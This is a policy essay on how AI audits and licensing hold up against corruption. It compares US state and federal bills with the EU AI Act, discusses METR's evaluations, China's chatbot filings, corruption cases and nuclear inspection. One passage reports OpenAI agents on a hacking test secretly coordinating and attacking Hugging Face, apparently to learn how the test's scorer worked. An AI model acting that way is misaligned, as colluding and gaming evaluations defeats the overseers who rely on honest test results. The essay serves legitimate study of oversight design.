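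The bill has two tiers of outside checks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in the past three years would have to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit. One that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

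Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or departed seriously from its plan.

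An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles Gujarat's accuracy bonus, since an auditor that overlooks a danger risks its business. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any frontier model, so the official who decides would have wide discretion.

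The bill is better designed for enforcement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General or the attorney general of any state that opted in could seek them. The GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry. The summary also lists Illinois's act among the state laws the bill aims to displace.

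### The European Commission can choose its own experts

The EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an annual auditor. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must test the models and reduce the risks themselves. The European Commission can run its own evaluation if a developer's information is insufficient or if it suspects a serious risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

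A scientific panel advises the European Commission and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. The EU appointed 60 of them in June, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

The developer neither chooses nor pays these experts, so the EU's approach is the closest to the Gujarat reform. But the Commission decides when to evaluate a model, and could go years without evaluating one from a favoured European developer. Developers still do most of the routine testing. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they should bring in external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless they have searched and cannot find qualified ones.

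### The laws compared

| | Illinois act | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, which needs a licensed IVO if very large | The Commission, for its own evaluations |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Who certifies and removes assessors | Nobody | A state agency, with the accountancy board handling complaints about accountants | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Commission |
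| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Details about the auditor, but not necessarily the audit | A redacted compliance audit | The panel's declarations of interest, but not necessarily the evaluation |
| Who rechecks | Nobody routinely | The agency, if someone complains | The Under Secretary oversees IVOs, and the GAO reports on their independence | The Commission can test a developer's claims, but nobody routinely repeats its tests |
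| Main penalties | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of them requires random assignment of auditors or routine backchecks.

In the earlier example of collusion over a $40 million false pass, the penalties had to total $200 million. In Illinois, the first fine would cover 0.5% of that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for a single violation would reach $200 million after 200 days if a court imposed the maximum. The EU's fine could reach $200 million for any developer with a turnover above about $6.7 billion. But the example assumed a 20% chance of exposure, which is optimistic when nobody has to repeat any tests.

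### How current evaluators work

Since no audit law has taken full effect, evaluators still depend on developers for access to their models. The best documented examples come from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models. METR is funded by donations and has a public policy on conflicts of interest. It also receives model access and free usage from the largest developers.

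In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

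- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the evidence.
- Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.
- OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. Its own handling of the incident and its plans for preventing another were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement.

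METR said that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and thought. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". Stan reported that the investigators used a model from the same family as some of the attackers.

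METR also acknowledged that its desire to keep good relationships with developers, and to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. It had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, saying that the desire for good relationships led it to offer companies a "silent exit option".

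An investigator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, even in a country with honest courts, though nothing here suggests that METR took a bribe or hid a finding. One LessWrong reader of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law might have to compel investigations of serious incidents. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

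METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over eleven weeks, again without payment but with free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers.

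METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that free tokens had not secured METR's agreement. However, readers had to trust METR about the evidence they could not see, and they would have to trust a less scrupulous evaluator in the same way.

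The Illinois act would improve on these arrangements by giving auditors a legal right to the records they need. It would do less about redaction, because Anthropic could probably still remove the same material as a trade secret, as long as it described and justified what it removed.

### Two proposals and the Gujarat reforms

Brundage and colleagues proposed a set of assurance levels in January 2026, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular AI systems at the lowest level to continuous monitoring at the highest. They want the lowest level to become standard for every frontier developer, and the next one to be the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

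The levels do not measure how much everyone else has to trust the auditor. A bribed auditor could investigate thoroughly, find a serious danger and leave it out of the report. Brundage and colleagues address this risk separately in their proposals on auditor independence.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers, which addresses the step Brundage and colleagues worry about most. Both ideas can be judged against the four parts of the Gujarat reform: random assignment, a flat fee from a central pool, backchecks and pay for accuracy.

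**Assignment.** Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, which are weaker than random assignment because a developer could still choose an auditor known for leniency. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors at random would remove that choice. It would need to draw lots in public, as Brazil did for its municipal audits, because developers could otherwise lobby its staff for the auditor they wanted.

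**Payment.** Brundage and colleagues do not settle on an alternative to having the client pay the auditor. A clearinghouse could collect the fees and pay the auditors. If it assigned auditors but let developers negotiate the fee, a developer could reward a friendly auditor by agreeing to a high fee.

**Backchecks.** The nearest equivalent to a backcheck in Brundage and colleagues' plan is the "auditor of auditors". PCAOB inspectors mostly review an accounting firm's files. If the auditor of auditors worked the same way, it would catch an auditor whose conclusions did not match its test logs, but could miss one that had agreed not to run a revealing test. A clearinghouse would be well placed to send a second team to repeat some of the tests, because it would know which auditors had no ties to the first auditor.

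Brundage and colleagues rely on the threat of losing accreditation rather than a bonus for accuracy. That seems wiser for AI, because a bonus might discourage auditors from reporting unfamiliar dangers.

Assigning auditors would probably work best when combined with central payment and backchecks, as it was in Gujarat. Illinois's agency already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and the legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge to fund central payment.

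### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have reasonable objections to opening their records to outside auditors. If an auditor copies a model's files or training methods, thieves have another place to steal them from. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is also partly about safety, since helping competitors move faster could make AI more dangerous.

Corruption strengthens this objection. An official who would take a bribe to approve a model might also sell its secrets, and a rival or a foreign intelligence service could pay more for those than the developer would for a false pass. A state with bribable officials should let very few of them see sensitive records, and only on the developer's premises. This risk justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but not letting the developer alone decide what to redact. A second auditor, bound by the same secrecy rules,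 could check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the published summary was fair.

Cost is a weaker objection, because the credits for METR's OpenAI inquiry were worth less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any developer that Illinois's audit rule covers. Money from a levy could buy those credits from the developer at a published price, so the auditor would not owe anyone a favour. Relying on donations and free credits also limits how many inquiries an evaluator can take on, and developers can stop providing the credits whenever they like.

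The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest problem to solve. If only three organisations can do the work, strict conflict-of-interest rules might disqualify all of them, and removing even one would cut the country's audit capacity by a third. Random assignment would still help. Suppose one of the three will sign anything. A developer that can choose its auditor will hire that one every year. Under an annual lottery, the developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting it each year, and about a 4% chance of getting it three years in a row. The lottery would help far less if all the auditors depended on the same few developers for other income.

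### If the certifier takes bribes

A corrupt certifier most weakens the safeguards that depend on its judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would decide whether an IVO was independent and whether its plan was adequate, so a bribed or pressured official could license an IVO friendly to a developer.

Revoking honest auditors' licences would do even more damage. The bill lets the Under Secretary revoke a licence if new technology has made an IVO's methods obsolete, which is easy to allege in AI. If the Under Secretary did this to the strictest of three IVOs, the other two would see that being strict could lose them their licences. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the Under Secretary would write the procedures for forming those panels.

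California's designation of IVOs has the same weakness, but less is at stake because no developer needs an IVO and a certificate does not defeat a lawsuit. The state's register of auditors is harder to abuse because registration mostly requires an auditor to supply information, which gives officials few grounds for refusal. They could still remove a strict auditor or ignore complaints about a lenient one.

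Illinois has no certifier for auditors, which removes the risk of a certifier being bribed but also lets developers choose a lenient auditor without paying a bribe.

Other provisions would survive better because they do not pass through the certifier:

- Deadlines for publication are easy for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a developer in Illinois has published its audit within 30 days, although not whether it has redacted too much.
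- California's rule that auditors keep their documents for ten years preserves evidence until a more honest official takes over, provided the auditor does not destroy it.
- Whistleblower protection gives an auditor's employees somewhere else to go. In California they can report to the attorney general or the labour commissioner.
- The GAO reports to Congress, so the Under Secretary could not suppress its findings about IVOs. It could not license or remove anyone either.

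Having several enforcers is probably the most valuable of these protections. If ten state attorneys general opted in to the FRONTIER Act, and each independently had a 20% chance of pursuing a powerful developer, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would act. In practice their decisions would be less independent, because all of them would start from the same redacted report. If the developer had removed the damaging passages, all ten might miss the problem.

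The EU's panel offers a similar advantage, since 60 experts are harder to bribe or intimidate than one official, and any formal concern they raise goes to the Commission. But the Commission selects the panel, runs the evaluations and imposes the fines. If it decided to protect a developer, the experts could warn it but couldn't make it act.

The choice between Illinois's act and the federal bill therefore depends on how much one trusts the Under Secretary. If the Under Secretary is honest, the federal system would be clearly better, because it has licensed IVOs, continuous access and much larger fines. But a captured Under Secretary would control which organisations could assess the largest developers anywhere in the country, and the bill would stop states from setting up their own audits.

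## How AI and internet regulators have behaved in practice

There is little direct evidence on AI oversight in corrupt settings. No audits have yet been done under the 2026 laws, so the nearest evidence comes from audits of ordinary AI systems, China's filing system for chatbots, and criminal cases at agencies that police the internet or buy government technology. Much of it comes from court cases and journalism, which show what some officials did, or allegedly did, but not how many others did the same without getting caught.

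### Audits that nobody had to publish

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. The audits cover systems such as facial recognition and software that predicts which hospital patients will get worse, and none concerns a frontier model.

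A study counted as an audit only if it was a structured, independent assessment of one system, with documented findings about its training data, behaviour or effects. Journalism, advocacy and reports on a country's "readiness" for AI did not qualify. Between ten and fifteen audits meet the strictest definition, including three Indian studies of commercial face and speech recognition and one in which researchers in Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

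The exact number depends on what is counted. A Chilean university group has published short summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and counting each separately would probably bring the total above twenty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the cases they found but not how they searched, so they may have missed some. But even if they missed two-thirds of all published audits, the true total would be under sixty.

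In March 2020, Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, delivered an audit of a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children by their risk of harm. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it. Officials could cite an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold the system actually used, it had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. A later audit of a national job-matching system was also never published.

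Nothing suggests that anyone paid to suppress these reports. Embarrassment is enough to explain the suppression, but the public would have seen the same thing if someone had paid a bribe. Eticas is bound by confidentiality and does not name the countries, so nobody can check whether more corrupt governments suppress more audits.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare mainly because nobody has to pay for them, and that auditors will appear once somebody does. Eticas's projects in these regions all happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN body chose to fund them, not because a law required them. The projects had small teams and modest budgets. Brazil's national AI plan allocates at most $21 million of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight, which is less than half of one percent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition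 of their money, and to secure publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress.

This would stop the local state from deciding whether to audit and whether to publish, a change that follows from the design version of the claim about corruption. But an international funder had also prompted the child-welfare audit, and that report still disappeared, so the contract probably matters more than the funder's good intentions.

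The argument that capacity is secondary is also weaker for frontier AI than for the systems Eticas examined. A small team can assess software that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, but few organisations anywhere can test a frontier model, and building that ability would take years even with funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves describe state capacity as "the binding constraint" on whether a system does any good, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can evacuate the village. They also have an interest in the conclusion that capacity is secondary, because Eticas carries out audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors.

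Auditors also need access to the systems they examine, which money does not always secure but a court can sometimes compel. Amnesty International, a well-funded organisation, tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match citizens' records, but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court over a facial recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations documented that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and it was declared unconstitutional.

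Cleaner government does not guarantee audits either. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one.

### How a chatbot gets approval in China

China has the nearest thing to a working licensing system for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet, runs it. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. (Bit Wise is a pseudonym.) For a chatbot open to the public, it goes roughly like this:

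1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It submits a second, more demanding filing. This includes a report on its own safety tests, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model before release.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
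5. The provincial office passes the filing up to the national regulator, which publishes the names of the services that succeed.

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also includes the last step, as well as a separate registration for products that only call a model someone else has already filed. The lawyers disagreed about some other parts of the process, including whether provincial officials run the tests or only forward the paperwork. They expected the tests to focus on politically sensitive content, so passing one is little evidence that a model is safe in other respects.

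Scholars disagree about whether the CAC's system is a registration or a licence. On paper it is a registration, but the CAC can withhold its acceptance until it is satisfied, so a company that wants to serve the Chinese public in effect needs a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, companies' internal use of AI and non-public research fall outside the system, and new versions of a model mostly go unrecorded.

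Many companies complete China's national filing process for generative AI services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 services had completed a national filing by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 more in January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice added 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868.

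The CAC does not publish who failed. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may do this for a long time without progress. A refusal therefore looks like a delay. ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months, though this varies widely by case.

A company that expects to earn $1 million a day from a new model would lose about $90 million if its filing took five months instead of two. An official who controlled the queue could cause or prevent that loss without formally refusing anyone, so a court would have no decision to review.

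### Whether anyone buys a filing

At least one head of the CAC took bribes. In March 2019 a court in Ningbo sentenced Lu Wei, who had run the agency in its early years, to 14 years in prison. The Japan Times' *China's former top internet regulator sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2019) reported that he accepted about 32 million yuan ($4.6 million) from companies and individuals who wanted help with regulatory issues or online promotion. He pleaded guilty and did not appeal. Prosecutors said he had taken bribes in almost every post he held, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s former internet tsar Lu Wei jailed for 14 years for bribery*.

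The case shows that people seeking help from regulators paid the man who became China's top internet regulator. It does not show that officials take bribes for AI filings, because Lu lost power years before the generative AI rules of 2023 and his offences went back to 2002, long before the CAC existed. Money may also not have been the only reason for his prosecution. The Communist Party had accused him of disloyalty too, and China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, wrote on the day he was sentenced that the real reasons for his downfall remained unclear. Punishing corruption selectively can scare officials into being loyal without stopping them from taking bribes.

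Lu took bribes averaging about $300,000 a year over 15 years. The three-month delay in the example would cost the company nearly twenty times what he took in total.

Neither Bit Wise nor ChinaTalk reports a company buying approval. This is weak evidence that the process is honest, since lawyers who guide clients through it have little reason to tell an interviewer about bribes. A published technical standard (translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) tells companies what to prepare, which probably limits what an official can sell, but the CAC does not publish the questions its own testers ask.

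There is better evidence of selective treatment for political reasons. Apple and Alibaba announced in February 2025 that they would bring AI features to iPhones in China. The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the applications had stalled at the CAC because of tension between China and the United States. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the service was cleared on 15 July 2026, 17 months after the announcement. Outsiders do not know when the companies applied or how complete their applications were.

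According to AppleWorld.Today, a CAC official had earlier said that foreign device makers would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used Chinese models that already had it. Apple did use a Chinese partner, so a preference for Chinese technology doesn't explain the wait. If the Financial Times' sources were right, the filing had become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, and the delay could have happened without any official gaining personally.

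Outsiders could test for favouritism if the CAC published the date of every application. With hundreds of filings, they could easily see whether politically connected companies had shorter waits than others. The same test would be nearly useless for frontier models in most countries, because a regulator with three developers to license makes too few decisions to compare.

### Indonesia's blocking team

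Indonesia bans all gambling, and its Communications and Digital Ministry must find and block gambling websites. In the autumn of 2024, Jakarta police arrested people who did this work and accused them of taking kickbacks to leave certain sites alone. *Government keen to break online gambling habit* (The Jakarta Post, 2024) reported that at least 12 ministry employees were arrested in the first week or so. By late November, police were holding 24 suspects, ten of them ministry employees, according to *Online gambling probe widened to ministry officials* (The Jakarta Post, 2024). The staff allegedly protected about 1,000 sites, according to *Illegal Online Gaming Hits Indonesia* (Asia Sentinel).

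Some of this has since led to convictions. On 26 August 2025 a Jakarta court convicted four men of jointly making gambling content accessible online, according to the records of Mahkamah Agung, Indonesia's supreme court. One got seven years in prison and the others five and a half. The evidence included five suitcases holding 20.7 billion rupiah, or about $1.3 million. But the convictions were not for bribery and do not establish who in the ministry took what. A day later the court sentenced another defendant in the affair to four years, according to VOI's *Defendant Online Judi Komdigi Darmawati Sentenced To 4 Years In Prison*.

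One of the four, Adhi Kismanto, had worked as an expert for the then minister despite failing the ministry's selection test. The court's list of evidence includes his CV and documents about hiring technical staff for the blocking system. An AI regulator will also depend on a few technical specialists whose work their managers cannot easily check. If one of them controlled the list of models that needed closer review, the honesty of the other staff would make little difference.

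The arrests began within about two weeks of a new president, Prabowo Subianto, taking office, and most of the suspects had worked at the ministry before then. The timing suggests that the change of government may have contributed, since a new government has less to lose from exposing what happened under the old one. That may be a weakness of corruption control in Indonesia, but it is also a reason to preserve records until someone is willing to investigate. Asia Sentinel complained that the authorities had not yet pursued the senior officials believed to be involved.

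The same ministry has also had a procurement corruption case, separate from the gambling one. In March 2026 The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026) reported that a corruption court had sentenced a former director-general to six years and one of his former directors to nine, over contracts for a temporary national data centre. Similar corruption might affect the purchase of computers for AI testing.

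This evidence does not show what share of gambling sites bought protection. If one site in a hundred did, the ministry's blocking was still mostly effective. If most of the large ones did, the blocking mainly helped the operators who paid by removing their competitors. The strong and graded versions of the claim about corruption differ on this point, so the case cannot settle which is right.

### Albania's AI minister and the agency behind it

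Albania has tried to use AI against corruption. Diella, a government chatbot launched in January 2025, became a "minister" later that year, and Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would eventually help evaluate public tenders. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs most of the state's digital systems.

Albania's special anticorruption prosecutors accuse the heads of AKSHI, the agency behind the country's AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an investigation by a network of journalists, reported alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors have examined 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the group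 chose the winners in advance, used threats and violence against competitors, and held one businessman against his will to make him drop a complaint.

These remain allegations. As of August 2026, prosecutors had indicted nobody, and an appeals court had overturned some of the asset seizures they had obtained. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. In October, the agency's former director was still under investigation and under a court order to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Rama responded that "we have to wait and see", according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*.

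AKSHI buys and runs technology but does not regulate AI developers, so its case provides little evidence about auditors. The case is more relevant to the hope that software can replace corruptible officials. Somebody has to decide which tenders the software processes, what counts as a good bid and who may change the settings, and in Albania that would be AKSHI, the agency under investigation. The government has promised that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but it has not fully explained how the system will oversee tenders.

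The state classified some of AKSHI's tenders as secret, so fewer outsiders could notice anything odd about them. Governments will want to classify some AI evaluations too, especially those about weapons and cyberattacks. If the allegations are true, a second team with the same clearance would be most useful for the parts of an AI audit that the fewest people are allowed to read.

Albania's prosecutors show that a corrupt state can police itself. According to Koha, the people they have arrested include a former president, the mayor of the capital and a deputy prime minister. Whatever the courts decide, the prosecutors have been willing to pursue people in power.

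### Vietnam's new law and its vehicle inspectors

Vietnam's AI law, which includes pre-deployment audits of high-risk systems, took effect in March 2026. It is too new to have a track record, so the closest available evidence is how Vietnam has run other inspections.

In 2024 a court in Ho Chi Minh City tried 254 people for bribery in Vietnam's vehicle inspections, in a case that reached from ordinary test centres to the top of the national inspection agency. It sentenced the agency's former director, Dang Viet Ha, to 19 years in prison for taking bribes. Mexico City's government had only overlooked the signs of cheating in its data, but in Vietnam the senior officials who should have been looking for cheating took a share of the bribes, so collecting more data for them would not have helped.

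So many of Vietnam's vehicle inspection centres closed during the bribery investigation in early 2023 that motorists queued for days, and the government brought in inspectors from the police and the army. Vietnam could do that because plenty of people know how to test a lorry's brakes. If a country had only three organisations able to test frontier models and arrested the staff of two, nobody could take over their work. The auditors would know that the government might therefore prefer to ignore bribery.

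Despite its poor corruption score, Vietnam has also prosecuted its own inspectors on a scale that few less corrupt states would attempt. Its AI law will not necessarily fail for the same reasons, especially since many of the systems it covers will belong to foreign companies that could face bribery charges in their home countries.

### The United States by the same standard

The United States does not license AI models, but its officials decide who may buy advanced chips from American companies and which developers get government contracts. These decisions are worth billions of dollars.

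In September 2025 The New York Times reported on two deals with the United Arab Emirates. An Emirati investment firm had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, to make a $2 billion investment. About two weeks after the announcement, the White House agreed to give the Emirates access to hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied that there was a conflict of interest. Nobody has proved bribery, but the reported conflict concerns the president's family, and officials who answer to him are badly placed to investigate it.

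Independent agencies were one American answer to this problem. By statute, a president could remove their commissioners only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In September 2025, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court let the president keep Rebecca Slaughter off the Federal Trade Commission without any such reason while it considered whether Congress may give commissioners this protection. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, as in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would never have had it. The case matters more to people who want a separate AI commission, because they can no longer count on a statute to protect its members from removal.

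Most influence over American AI policy is lawful. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions about what could happen, and they do not measure how often it does.

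The sums have grown since those interviews. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to spend on elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of regulation. Commonwealth Edison's illegal favours in Illinois were worth about $1.3 million. A developer that can lawfully spend many times that amount has little need to bribe anyone.

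Rival funds may partly offset each other's influence, and a debate between companies is healthier than advice from only one. But all the money comes from people with a stake in AI, so the funds are likely to neglect any question on which those people agree, such as how strict a regulator should be about trade secrets.

People also move between government and the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models, later joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, before he became the president's science adviser. Neither move was improper, and a government that refused to hire from the industry would understand the technology less well. The danger, which cooling-off periods are meant to address, is that officials may favor companies they used to work for or hope to join.

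Corruption indices rate the United States as much less corrupt than Indonesia, Albania and Vietnam, and they are probably right about petty bribery. But they are a poor guide to the kinds of influence that matter most for AI, nearly all of which are legal or at least unproven. An American developer can openly spend money to elect legislators who will not write a rule, while an Indonesian website owner allegedly paid an official to ignore one.

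### Licensing as favour or punishment

Critics of licensing fear that a government would use it to reward friends and punish enemies, and there is some evidence for this. Lu Wei took money from companies that wanted regulatory help. Indonesian officials allegedly sold exemptions from a ban. Apple's filing in China appears to have been held up over a trade dispute. In each case the official could withhold something valuable, and outsiders could not easily tell an honest delay from a corrupt one.

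Officials can still reward and punish AI companies in many ways without a licensing law. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful uses the military may make of a product. Anthropic sued, calling the measures retaliation, and the first court rulings were divided on whether to suspend them. Whether or not the measures were justified, the government put heavy pressure on a frontier developer without having a licence to revoke. Officials could use export permits, contracts and antitrust cases in similar ways.

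This reply is partly right, but it does not show that licensing would be harmless. A developer can survive without government contracts, as most companies do, but not without permission to release its product. Licensing would therefore give developers more to lose, even if it gave officials no new motive, and in the economic models bribes are larger when more is at stake. The reply works better for audits, because an auditor who can publish a finding but not block a release has less to offer in return for a bribe.

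A licensing law could also make some of the existing pressure public if it required the regulator to publish applications, give written reasons for refusals and defend them in court. China's system does not do the first two. These requirements would not stop a determined government, but officials would have to give their reasons in writing, and a court or newspaper could later disprove a false one.

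Deadlines are harder to get right. Suppose the law gives a regulator 90 days to decide. If silence counts as approval, an official can no longer extort money by delaying, but a bribed official can let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. If silence counts as refusal, the dangerous model stays off the market, but officials can also block any company the minister dislikes by not responding. Sending overdue cases to a second body, such as a court or a panel that the regulator does not appoint, avoids both problems as long as that body is honest and has someone who understands the test results. In a small country, everyone with that expertise may already work for the regulator or the developer.

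## Treaty inspection and what it implies for international AI governance

A country without enough honest experts could let foreigners check its AI developers. Governments already accept foreign checks on their nuclear material, airlines and banks, because one state's false report can endanger people in others. The international bodies that run these checks allow for a government lying or not knowing what happens in its territory. They differ in how much of the checking they leave to the government itself.

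### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make bombs. Each state keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the agency. Foreign inspectors then weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and install cameras that record between visits. They also calculate how much material is unaccounted for:

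$$M = B + A - R - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $A$ is what the plant added, $R$ is what it removed and $E$ is the stock that inspectors find at the end. If the plant's operators are honest, $M$ should be close to zero, but measurement errors keep it from being exactly zero.

Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the standard error of $M$ is 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a diversion and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest diversion they can detect is about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so accounting alone could miss enough plutonium for 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals. Accounting works much better at ordinary reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

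North Korea is the best evidence that inspection can work under a dishonest government. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that it had separated plutonium more than once. This counts against the strong claim that oversight requires low state corruption, since North Korea has no independent courts or press and the inspectors still caught a false report. But the agency could not force North Korea to act on the finding. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

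Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, although part of it was at a site they regularly visited. They had checked only the material Iraq declared. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors can also take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state can decline it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021.

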